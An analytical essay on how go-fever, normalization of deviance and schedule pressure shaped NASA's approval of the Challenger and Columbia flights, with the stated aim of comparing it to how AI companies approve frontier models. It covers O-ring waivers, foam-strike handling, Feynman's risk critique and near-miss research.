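# Go-fever in the Challenger and Columbia decisions as a model for approving AI systems

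## What is go-fever, and how was a shuttle launch approved?

Go-fever is momentum to go ahead that leads an organization to discount reasons to stop. The phrase comes from the American space program, and astronauts and commentators have applied it to the Apollo 1 fire of 1967 and the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, all of them fatal. Before both shuttle accidents, NASA managers cleared the vehicle to fly even though the agency had evidence of the fault that would destroy it.

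People compare NASA's procedure with how an AI company approves training or releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) because in both, a few senior people decide based on summaries from subordinates who know the system better, and the organization wants to proceed. Four problems in the shuttle decisions might recur at an AI company. NASA was under schedule pressure, and it gradually accepted known damage, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance. The burden of proof shifted to the engineers who wanted to stop, and warnings dropped out of the summaries on their way up to senior managers.

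### The two accidents

A shuttle on the launch pad consisted of a winged orbiter for the crew, a large external fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Report to the President* (1986), NASA divided the management of these parts among three centers. Johnson, in Houston, managed the orbiter. Marshall, in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the main engines, the tank and the boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol supplied the boosters. Kennedy, in Florida, assembled the parts and launched the shuttle.

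Challenger lifted off on mission 51-L on January 28, 1986, after a freezing night. Aboard were Francis Scobee, Michael Smith, Ellison Onizuka, Judith Resnik, Ronald McNair, Gregory Jarvis and Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher. Thiokol built the shuttle's boosters in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them. The O-rings in one joint of the right-hand booster failed, hot gas burned through, and the escaping flame reached the external tank. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven died. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, and the day before the launch Thiokol had at first advised in writing against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit.

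Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, with Rick Husband, William McCool, Michael Anderson, David Brown, Kalpana Chawla, Laurel Clark and Ilan Ramon aboard. About 82 seconds after liftoff, a piece of insulating foam came off the external tank and broke a hole in the leading edge of the left wing. Foam had struck orbiters on earlier flights. This time, engineers who had seen the launch film asked for images of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, and managers declined to get them. On February 1, after the crew had worked in orbit for two weeks, hot gas entered the wing through the hole during re-entry, and the orbiter broke up over Texas, killing all seven. In Columbia's case, "the decision" therefore refers both to launching with the foam problem unsolved and to turning down the request for images.

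### The term, and why it does not mean recklessness

The usual story is that NASA people coined "go-fever" after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in their capsule during a rehearsal on the ground. The testimony for this dates from about three decades later. In *Interview with R. Walter Cunningham* (1998), recorded by the American television series NOVA, Cunningham, a member of Apollo 1's backup crew, said of himself and his colleagues that "we all had this go fever". According to the catalogue entry for NOVA's *Interview with Walter "Wally" Schirra* (1998), Schirra, who commanded that crew, called both Apollo 1 and Challenger cases of it. The linguist Laurence Horn (2006), in *"go fever" (go know)*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, wondered whether people had applied the label to Apollo 1 and Columbia only in retrospect. The term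 was certainly in use by July 2005, when a Canadian newspaper reported that NASA's administrator was comfortable the agency did not have go-fever, a passage preserved in the Double-Tongued Dictionary's *go fever* entry.

Cunningham's account of how go-fever develops is more useful than his account of its origin. He told NOVA that when an item failed a check at the contractor's plant, the team would set it aside and carry on with other work. The unresolved items piled up. As the launch date approached, people had to clear them quickly, and they were inclined to accept resolutions they would have refused earlier. He also described a game called "holding up the umbrella". The people training the crew and the people testing the spacecraft all knew that a delay was coming, but none of them wanted to be the first to ask for it, because everybody else would then shelter under the same delay and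 finish their own late work. Managers can therefore think a schedule is sound when hardly anyone working under them believes in it.

Go-fever affects whether people recognize a risk as unjustified, so it differs from recklessness in the sense of knowingly taking such a risk. NASA had not classified the Apollo 1 rehearsal as hazardous, even though it put three men in a sealed cabin full of pressurized pure oxygen. A speaker in NASA's *Apollo 1 Fire* (2019), a recording of a panel of Apollo veterans, explains that the rules of the time reserved that label for tests involving, for example, fueled vehicles or high-pressure tanks. Cunningham said on the same panel that the crews would not have flown if they hadn't thought they could overcome the faults they knew of. In 1998 he had called some of those faults "totally intolerable". The two remarks are compatible because the crews were confident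 in their own flying, an attitude he described as "We're so good we can fly the crates they packed these things in."

The shuttle managers also believed that their flights were safe. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither Thiokol's management nor the project managers at Marshall regarded O-ring damage as a critical risk. They thought there was ample margin to fly with it, so long as technicians had first leak-checked the joint at 200 pounds per square inch. The commission had letters and memos from before the accident as well as later testimony. The earlier documents matter because managers under investigation have an incentive to remember being confident. More senior officials did not know the joint's recent history, and the commission judged it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything, though that judgment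 can't be tested. Columbia's managers had come to treat foam strikes as damage to repair between flights.

"Go-fever" has a weakness as a diagnosis because people apply the term after a disaster, and seldom to an organization that pressed on in the same spirit and avoided one. It therefore helps to look at the launch approval procedure, which was the same for the flights that returned safely.

### From the contractor's signature to the launch

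NASA approved shuttle launches through the Flight Readiness Review. The review moved up through four levels of management, from the contractors at Level IV to headquarters at Level I.

The Associate Administrator for Space Flight, at headquarters, started the process with a directive that set the dates. Each contractor then certified in writing to the responsible NASA project manager, at Level III, that its hardware was ready to fly. Marshall also held a presentation for its center director, and Kennedy's director chaired a review of the launch equipment. Next, the people in charge of each element of the shuttle endorsed a Certification of Flight Readiness to the Level II program manager at Johnson. They attested that they had completed manufacture, assembly, test and checkout, and they passed on the contractor's assurance that design and performance were up to standard. About two weeks before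 launch, the Associate Administrator chaired the Level I review, a conference with NASA's chief engineer, the program manager, the center directors, the project managers and senior people from the contractors.

A Mission Management Team took responsibility for the shuttle's readiness 48 hours before launch and kept it until the crew had climbed out after landing and ground staff had made the orbiter safe. One day before the planned launch, the team held the L-1 meeting to close open work, review new or continuing anomalies and hear the weather forecast. Because the team's duties extended through the flight, a Mission Management Team was in charge of Columbia while the engineers were asking for images.

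For Challenger the record of who signed what is fairly complete.

| Level | Who | What they signed or decided | What they had before them on the O-rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV, contractor | Joseph Kilminster, Morton Thiokol | January 9: certificate of readiness for the booster set | Thiokol's own test results and flight history; the certificate mentions neither |
| III, project office | Lawrence Mulloy, booster project manager, Marshall | January 15: endorsement of the certificate, together with Kilminster | The history of damage, and a formal bar to launching that he had himself imposed and waived |
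| II, program | Arnold Aldrich, program manager, Johnson | Received the elements' certifications | No mention of O-rings in the 51-L papers; he did not know of the bar or the waivers |
| I, headquarters | Jesse Moore, Associate Administrator | January 23: directive declaring 51-L ready once staff had closed the remaining open work | The same papers, and the memory of a July 1985 briefing on O-ring erosion, which the project office had presented as dealt with |
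| Mission Management Team | Senior managers, supporting Moore and Aldrich | January 27: decision to go on with the countdown and fueling | Nothing |

The commission concluded that NASA had followed its process in a procedural sense. Mulloy testified that everyone knew about the O-rings and that the concern was in the readiness record all the way up to the L-1 meeting. The commission went through several inches of paperwork for 51-L and found no mention of it. Its finding carries more weight than his recollection, although Moore's briefing the previous July shows that headquarters had at least heard erosion mentioned.

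Moore and Aldrich had no independent information about the boosters. They had the project office's endorsement of Thiokol's certificate, and a problem moved up a level if the people below put it on the agenda. They might have learned about the O-ring problem in two other ways. Engineers from Thiokol and Marshall had spent 1985 running pressure tests on small-scale joints, and some of them were increasingly worried, but their task force did not report to Level II. Each readiness review also covered anomalies from earlier flights. The material for 51-L reached the top two levels but left out the O-rings.

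On January 27, the Mission Management Team had its last chances to stop the launch. High crosswinds forced it to call off that day's attempt shortly after noon. In a half-hour discussion afterward, it polled everyone involved on whether to try again the next morning, and nobody brought up the boosters. The team met again at two o'clock, with a forecast of about eleven hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit, and discussed how the cold would affect the water drains, the eyewash and shower water, and the fire suppression system at the pad. It decided to switch on heaters in the orbiter and proceed, and asked its members to call if any problem came up. A problem did come up that evening, at a teleconference between Thiokol and Marshall, but the Marshall manager Stanley Reinartz decided not to take it to Level II.

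The approval chain included no signature from anyone without a stake in the hardware. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted with surprise that after many hours of testimony no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. No safety representative sat on the Mission Management Team. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's maintainability, reliability and quality assurance, and another spent a tenth.

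### Criticality, anomalies, constraints and waivers

NASA did have formal devices for forcing a dangerous problem upward, and the booster joint set off all of them.

The first was a grading of components by the consequences of their failure. A part was Criticality 1 if its failure would lead to the loss of the crew or the vehicle. It was Criticality 1R (R for redundant) if it had a backup and both would have to fail to cause that loss. Lower grades covered parts whose failure would lose only the mission, and all remaining parts. Analysts had to assume the worst conditions when assigning grades. Any part that did not meet the fail-safe design requirement was graded Criticality 1 and could fly only under a waiver, a signed permission to depart from the requirement.

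NASA had listed the joints between booster segments, or field joints, as Criticality 1 rather than 1R since December 1982, even though each had two O-rings, a primary and a secondary. It did so because the metal parts of the joint move apart as pressure builds inside the motor just after ignition, and the rubber has to keep touching both sides of the widening gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, told the commission that in bench tests an O-ring kept contact for about the first 170 milliseconds but could not keep it up to full operating pressure. If gas eroded through the primary ring after that point, the secondary would probably not be sealing the joint.

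Even so, the commission found that most of Thiokol and Marshall's problem reports continued to list the field joint as 1R. A tracking system at Marshall still did on March 7, 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. A manager who read "1R" on a report of a scorched primary ring would reasonably have assumed that a working backup ring sat behind it. A neighboring joint, at the booster's nozzle, really was 1R, which made the confusion more likely.

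The commission defined an anomaly as an unexpected event or an unexplained departure from past experience, and the rules required staff to record and explain it. Marshall counted both erosion of the O-rings and blow-by, the escape of hot gas past a ring, as anomalies. It was unclear whom Marshall then had to tell. Until 1983 the project offices had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to Level II. A revision that year limited this to hardware that several elements shared and the physical interfaces between them. Johnson's own director of safety, reliability and quality assurance had proposed the change, and he later described it as streamlining for a program that had finished its test flights. A 1981 letter still seemed to require that flight anomalies go to Level II, but its attached sample form came from the test flights, so a reader could conclude that the letter no longer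 applied. The commission found little agreement about which document applied to whom.

The strongest check was the launch constraint, a formal bar to launching, imposed for a safety problem serious enough to justify not flying. On mission 51-B in April 1985, hot gas got past the primary O-ring of a nozzle joint and eroded the secondary. The primary lost 0.171 inches, compared with the maximum of 0.070 projected by a review that February, and the secondary lost 0.032 inches, compared with a projected 0.004. The commission calculated that a field joint exceeding its projection by the same proportion would erode by 0.225 inches. Without a dependable secondary O-ring, that could mean losing the vehicle and crew.

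Marshall responded in July 1985 by placing a launch constraint on mission 51-F and the launches after it. Formally, the shuttle now had to stay on the ground by default until someone resolved the problem or signed a waiver. Mulloy had the power both to impose the constraint and to waive it, and he waived it six times in a row before 51-L, so the flights continued. The rules required project offices to inform Level II of any launch constraint, but Marshall told no one outside the center.

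## How did known damage come to count as normal?

The shuttle's designers expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings, and they wrote a rule against the external tank shedding debris. Tests and early flights contradicted both expectations. NASA and its contractors kept flying and gradually revised what they counted as acceptable, usually with an analysis for each step. Few of the steps look outrageous on their own.

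### The booster joint before the first flight

In each field joint, the rim of one steel segment, the tang, fitted into a U-shaped channel on the next, the clevis, and the two O-rings filled the gap between them. Thiokol had calculated that the pressure of ignition would push the metal surfaces together and squeeze the rings harder. But in 1977, when its engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of an ignited motor, the surfaces moved apart, which engineers called joint rotation. Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the gap at the primary O-ring opened by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch.

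Thiokol reported the result to Marshall but doubted that it mattered, and scheduled no further test to settle the point. Marshall's engineers disagreed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then wrote two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent to the chief engineer for the booster motor. The first, in January 1978, called shims to tighten the joint "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The second, a year later, described Thiokol's defense of the design as "completely unacceptable" and warned that rotation could make the secondary O-ring lose contact with its sealing surface. The commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. In February 1979 Ray took the data to two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one of them thought the joint required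 more of the O-ring than its makers had intended, and suggested considering a different type of seal.

NASA kept the joint but switched to thicker shims and larger O-rings. In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for more full-scale tests, including a burst test with one O-ring removed. The program replied that tests already completed or under way met the intent of the request.

In November 1980 NASA listed the joint as Criticality 1R, with the R indicating a backup, but acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify that the backup would work once the motor had passed about 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. Only after further tests in 1982 did Marshall's managers accept that the backup, a secondary ring, stopped working at that point, and they removed the R on December 17. On March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth mission, Michael Weeks at NASA headquarters signed the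 waiver that the new grade required. Two NASA managers told the commission that the purpose was to let that mission fly. Weeks denied this and recalled that people in the program considered the booster one of their least worrying components.

The new grade changed few minds. Glynn Lunney, the shuttle program manager at the time, testified that he had still expected two working seals except when the parts' dimensions combined badly. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying on a single seal, told investigators that he had thought the joint "was already 1R".

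### Erosion with a limit

The first damage in flight occurred on the second shuttle mission, STS-2, in November 1981, when hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. This was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary O-ring in a field joint recovered after a flight. Nobody raised the erosion at the Level I review for the third mission, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

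O-ring damage became common with the tenth flight, mission 41-B, in February 1984. The commission's flight-by-flight table lists eroded or overheated O-rings on two of the first nine missions and twelve of the next fifteen. The O-rings from one of the first nine couldn't be inspected because its boosters were lost at sea.

A safety check probably caused much of the increase. Before launch, technicians pumped gas between the two O-rings to see whether the joint leaked. A layer of putty lay between the rings and the burning propellant. At low pressure the putty could hold the gas and hide a bad ring, so NASA and Thiokol raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure left holes in the putty, and at ignition each hole could focus a jet of hot gas on the ring. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 percent to 56 percent after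 the first pressure increase and to 88 percent after the second. In the field joints, it rose from one flight in nine to six in fifteen, by a count of the commission's table, though the commission's text puts the later figure at over half. The check can't account for all the damage, since Thiokol had also switched to a new putty in 1983 and some of the damaged flights were cold.

Brian Russell of Thiokol suspected as early as April 1984 that the leak check contributed to the erosion, and Mulloy agreed under questioning that it made holes in the putty. They kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure the joint had passed a genuine test. That was a defensible tradeoff, but managers later made the 200-pound check a condition of flying safely, even though it was a likely cause of the erosion they were accepting.

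After 41-B, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, a margin of less than 6 percent. The Level I review in March 1984 relied on these figures to approve the next flight with the possibility of some erosion. When a commissioner asked Mulloy what he meant by a wide margin, he compared the worst erosion yet seen in a field joint, 0.053 inches, with a later test in which a ring had sealed after losing 0.125 inches. That gave him a factor of nearly two and a half. Measuring from the worst damage seen so far, instead of the worst predicted, makes a margin look wider as long as actual damage stays below the prediction.

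Mission 51-C flew in January 1985 with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, colder than on any earlier flight. Hot gas blew past the primary rings of two field joints and, for the first time, heated a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol told the commission that this was worse than a jet striking a ring that had already sealed, because the ring was eroding before it had closed the gap and might not seal in time. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made blow-by more likely and that the same could happen on the next flight. Thiokol judged the condition undesirable but acceptable.

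51-B flew three months later, and its nozzle-joint erosion far exceeded the predicted maximum. Mulloy said the prediction applied only to a primary ring that sealed, and this one never had. Marshall blamed the old 100-pound leak check, which could miss such a ring, and raised the nozzle check to 200. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint was suspect too. He replied that the field joints already had the stronger check. That answer deals with one way a ring might fail to seal, but gives no reason to trust the model about the others.

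### Six waivers

Under Marshall's 1980 rules, a serious open problem was a constraint on launching until engineers had fixed its cause or had sufficient reason to conclude it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy, who imposed the constraint after 51-B, described a milder requirement. He said his staff only had to present the latest damage at each Flight Readiness Review and confirm that it was within their experience and that the earlier analysis still held. He waived the constraint for six flights, and nozzle O-rings came back eroded or overheated from five of them. Marshall's problem report on the field joints, one of which would later destroy Challenger, listed no such constraint.

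In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems, although Thiokol's task force was still looking for a repair. Russell testified that Marshall's director of engineering wanted long-standing problems off the list. When the commission's chairman asked why he had proposed closing this one, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's last launch, Marshall's tracking staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear said this was a mistake and that they had rejected the request. That last flight, 51-L, went through its reviews with no open constraint and no seventh waiver on record.

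### Foam

The original rule on foam was strict. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the external tank, apart from the normal wearing away of heat protection during ascent. It required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand impacts of only 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a paperclip falling from a table. Despite this rule, the tank shed debris on the shuttle's first flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 of Columbia's tiles. Engineers said afterward that they would have had trouble clearing Columbia for launch if they had known what the tank would shed. Over the life of the program, orbiters returned with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles.

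NASA's main tool for such events was the In-Flight Anomaly, a declaration that obliged a named part of the organization to solve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. After STS-7 in 1983, managers closed the foam anomaly because technicians had repaired the tiles, and the readiness papers contained no explanation of why the foam had come off. By 1990 people at NASA were calling foam strikes a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. In 1992 NASA launched for the first time with a foam anomaly still open, and in 1993 it closed two as "in-family", or within previous experience. After an unusually bad flight in 1997, engineers spent nine more missions altering the foam on one part of the tank. Managers closed that anomaly when shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the board found was roughly the same as before.

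Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-sculpted wedge where a strut joined the tank to the orbiter. The ramp had shed foam on at least six flights before Columbia's last.

| Mission | Foam lost at the ramp | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Edge of a larger patch, up to 28 inches across | Blamed trapped gas and made vent holes in nearby foam |
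| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | One office called it an accepted risk, another no safety issue |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | None; nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | None; nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Declared no anomaly; asked for a study |

On STS-112 the foam tore a gouge three inches deep in the insulation of a ring attached to one of the boosters. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly. Program managers, under Ron Dittemore, declined, which they had never done before after a known loss of foam from the ramp. They instead assigned the tank's project office an "action" to find the cause. Unlike an anomaly, an action did not have to be resolved before the next launch. Its deadline moved from December 5 until after the planned return of STS-107, Columbia's mission,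 so STS-113 and then STS-107 could fly before the office had to report the cause. (Shuttles did not always fly in numerical order.) The board thought the deadline for a section of the space station had also influenced the managers.

On October 31, Jerry Smelser, who ran the tank project, presented the case for flying STS-113. He noted in his slides that foam had never caused damage that threatened a flight, and that experienced workers had applied the foam. He also wrongly said that nothing in the ramp's design or process had changed. He described the chance of losing foam as "no higher/no lower than previous flights". If true, that meant only that the next tank was as likely to shed foam as the last one.

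The safety office at headquarters added an estimate that the same area had a 99 percent chance of keeping its foam. The board called the calculation "sleight-of-hand". It covered 61 flights, leaving out the earlier known losses, and it included the right-hand ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam. The figure presumably came from one loss among 122 ramps, or 0.8 percent. Using the 72 flights with usable pictures of the left ramp, the board calculated a loss rate of about 10 percent. The board's count includes Columbia's own loss and two that NASA had missed, but even the four losses known in October 2002 would have given nearly 6 percent.

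At the review, NASA's head of safety questioned the rationale, and the participants changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". NASA defined the first as a threat that people understood and knew to be harmless, and the second as a threat that they understood, could not eliminate and thought unlikely to recur. Foam loss met neither definition, because nobody had established its cause and it kept happening. STS-113 then flew at night, and no camera recorded whether its tank shed foam. The rules required review papers to discuss a strike only if it was classed as an In-Flight Anomaly, and the papers for Columbia's flight do not discuss the STS-112 strike.

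### Vaughan's cycle

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (first published in 1996), Diane Vaughan (2015) developed the idea of the normalization of deviance from the O-ring record. She found a repeating cycle. NASA officially acknowledges a sign of danger from a flight or test. Engineers study the evidence and often make a repair. A review then accepts the remaining risk, which widens the definition of acceptable risk, and the shuttle flies and returns safely. When the next sign appears, people compare it with what they accepted last time rather than with the original design. The designers' standard for O-ring erosion was zero. After 41-B the working standard was 0.090 inches, and after 51-C it also allowed hot gas to get past a primary ring. The foam record follows the same pattern, although there a category shifted rather than a measurement.

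In *System Effects*, an essay comparing the two accidents, Vaughan argues that experienced engineers didn't notice the drift because the signs looked different before anyone knew the outcome. Some signs were mixed, because a damaged flight would be followed by a clean one. The O-ring data support this. Two clean flights came just before 51-C, and after it the field joints came back undamaged six times in a row. Other signs were weak because the circumstances seemed too strange to recur. Thiokol, for example, described the weather before 51-C as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Others, such as foam strikes, became routine, and people came to take the repetition as evidence that the machine was working as expected.

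Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagreed, writing that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'" in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, the engineering analysis and the safe returns had convinced people that flying was safe. She also points out that NASA did stop flights to fix faults it recognized as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Feynman was describing the actual risk and Vaughan was describing what the decision-makers believed it to be.

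Her theory fits the managers and the official record better than it fits some of the engineers, who had not come to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the company had "mistakenly accepted" flying without fear of failure, and that he feared losing a shuttle. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, thought the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. He told the commission he had said so, though "not to the right people".

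Ordinary learning follows much the same steps. An engineer who finds unexpected wear, studies it and rightly concludes that it is harmless has also widened the definition of acceptable. The two cases differ in whether the analysis explains the cause well enough to predict what will happen next. The erosion model failed that test on 51-B. NASA was still studying its trapped-gas explanation for the foam loss in 2003, and the Columbia board's experiments suggested that other mechanisms might be at work.

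### What a run of safe flights can prove

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman attacked the reasoning behind the margins. Officials had argued before 51-L that erosion on 51-C had reached only a third of the ring's radius, while a ring had to be cut a full radius deep before it failed, so they had "a safety factor of three". A safety factor is the strength a structure has beyond what it needs to carry its expected load undamaged. Feynman wrote that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under that load, the design has failed and has no safety factor. The rings were not supposed to erode, and without knowing why they did, nobody could rule out three times as much erosion on the next flight.

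Feynman had a similar complaint about the model that predicted erosion. Thiokol and NASA had fitted a curve to data on a similar material, but the data differed from the curve by up to a factor of two in either direction. That scatter alone made twice the predicted erosion reasonably possible, before allowing for the unpredictable holes in the putty.

Feynman also found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 24. Feynman thought that great care might bring that rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that these were unmanned rockets and that on a manned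 vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

Engineers' estimates differed from one another as well as from management's. The manufacturer's engineers put the chance of main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's management again put it at 1 in 100,000.

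Before Challenger's last mission, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. To see what that record could prove, suppose that every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights is then (1 − *p*)^24. The largest *p* that the record leaves standing at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5 percent of the time:

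(1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

A record of 24 safe flights is compatible with a loss rate of almost 12 percent, or about one in every nine launches, though that is an upper limit and not a best guess. The record was also nearly useless for deciding between the engineers' risk estimate and the managers'. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79 percent chance if the true risk was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and a chance of over 99.9 percent if it was the managers' 1 in 100,000. NASA would have needed about 300,000 launches without a loss to show from the flight record alone that the managers were right. By the time Columbia broke up, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 missions, or 1 in 57.

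The slides on foam at the STS-113 review cited 112 flights without dangerous damage. By the same arithmetic, that record is consistent with a risk of up to 2.6 percent per flight. But most of those flights had no known loss of foam from the ramp, so they are little evidence of what happens when a large piece comes off. Foam had come off the ramp six times, counting the two losses that nobody had spotted. Six safe returns are consistent with a risk of disaster as high as 39 percent each time.

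The sum wrongly assumes that the risk was the same on every flight, when it varied with the temperature, the putty, and the size and path of the foam. It also treats a flight with scorched rings as no different from a perfect one. Feynman argued that a sizable risk should produce troubles and near failures before it causes a loss, and the shuttle had produced plenty of both. Engineers can use such evidence by estimating the chance of each step toward an accident. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback did this for the orbiter's tiles in 1990. They put the risk of losing a shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per mission, with debris responsible for some 40 percent of it. NASA praised the work, but the Columbia board judged that the agency had not made full use of it.

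### How people read a near miss

Psychological experiments suggest that people misread this kind of evidence even without NASA's procedures or launch schedule. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that organizations learn more easily from obvious failures than from events in which luck helped avert one. In one experiment, students ran a simulated vehicle's daily operations, with estimates of possible damage to its wheels and payoffs that depended on the exercise. Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same failure data but only one group an extra paragraph about a near miss, then compared the groups' choices.

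Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about a household and a planned cruise threatened by hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. According to the abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger afterward and made riskier decisions. A near miss can also prompt people to act, so the effect depends on how they interpret it. These were individual choices in invented situations, so they can't show how a team of engineers with test data would behave. But the results make it more plausible that NASA's managers sincerely found the safe landings reassuring.

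NASA had a near miss of this sort in December 1988, when debris from a booster's nose cap struck Atlantis on STS-27R. The orbiter landed with 707 damage marks and one missing tile. By luck, the missing tile was over a thick aluminum plate. The mission's commander, Robert Gibson, later told the Columbia board that hot gas might otherwise have burned through. Managers closed the anomaly because the nose cap was getting an improved material, a reasonable fix for that one source of debris. During the flight, Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the orbiter's robot arm. When foam hit Columbia fourteen years and many safe landings later, managers declined to ask for pictures of the wing.

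## How much did the schedule push the decisions?

The managers who accepted scorched O-rings and falling foam also had schedules to meet. Schedule pressure can take the form of an order from above, a manager's decision to accept a known danger because removing it would take too long, or an unstated assumption about which kinds of problem are worth a delay. Investigators found no such order behind either accident. They did find managers trading safety for time, though the clearest case did not involve the O-rings or the foam. The unstated assumption is the hardest of the three to prove, but it fits both accidents best.

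### Fifteen flights for 1986

NASA had promoted the shuttle as a routine and economical way into space, and keeping costs down depended on flying often. One early plan was for a mission a week, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. By 1985 NASA had lowered its goal to 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew five missions in 1984 and nine in 1985, and had scheduled 15 for 1986. The commission judged that nine had already strained the system and that NASA probably could not have managed 15.

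Spare parts were one limit. For years managers had put off buying them to free money for more urgent work, and by early 1986 NASA had only 32,000 of the 50,000 items it needed. Technicians took parts from one orbiter to make another ready. Before Challenger's last mission, they took 45 parts, from ordinary bolts to a fuel cell, of the roughly 300 it required. Horace Lamberth, the director of shuttle engineering at Kennedy, expected the shortage to bring the program "to our knees" that spring.

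The schedule also strained crew training. The two simulators could prepare crews for 12 to 15 flights a year at most, and late changes to cargo and crew kept delaying the work that had to be done first. Harold Draughon, who managed mission integration at Johnson, said he spent more than half his time on unimportant items, such as chicken eggs, because they arrived so late. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the commission that crews later in 1986 would not have been ready, and that for the first time "somebody was going to have to stand up and say" a launch had to be delayed. Walter Cunningham had described the people preparing Apollo 1 as similarly reluctant to be the first to call for a delay.

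At Kennedy, many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. On January 6, 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious incident in which liquid oxygen drained away less than five minutes before the planned launch of 61-C, the mission before Challenger's.

These shortages did not make an O-ring leak, but the pace of flights affected the joint more directly by leaving too little time to learn from the previous mission. The Level I review for 51-L took place on January 15, while 61-C was still in orbit. Four days later, technicians finished inspecting the boosters from 61-C and found erosion in a field joint and damage at both nozzles. The results were available for Marshall's review the day before the launch, but the higher-level formal reviews were over by then. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of the Marshall center history *Power to Explore*, notes that Mulloy had reported no anomalies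 from 61-C on January 15, and treats this as a sign of his confidence in the joints. The dates suggest instead that he reported none because the inspection was unfinished. Earlier reviewers had accepted similar damage, so the findings might not have changed the decision.

### The rumor about the White House

By January 28, 1986, Challenger's mission was six months behind its original launch date. NASA had planned it for July 1985, then moved it to November and then to January, mostly because of changes in cargo. In January, NASA postponed the launch in stages from the 22nd to the 26th, largely because the previous shuttle mission, 61-C, had flown late. NASA called off the launch on the 26th because bad weather was forecast. On the 27th, a faulty hatch handle held up the countdown, and by the time technicians had dealt with it, the crosswinds were too strong to launch.

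President Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address on the evening of the 28th. After the accident, a rumor spread that officials had wanted Challenger in orbit so that its crew could join the speech by live link. The commission questioned everyone who had played a key role in the launch decision, and all of them denied under oath that there had been outside pressure. People with smaller roles said the same in sworn statements. Those who would have had to arrange a link told investigators that no one had planned one.

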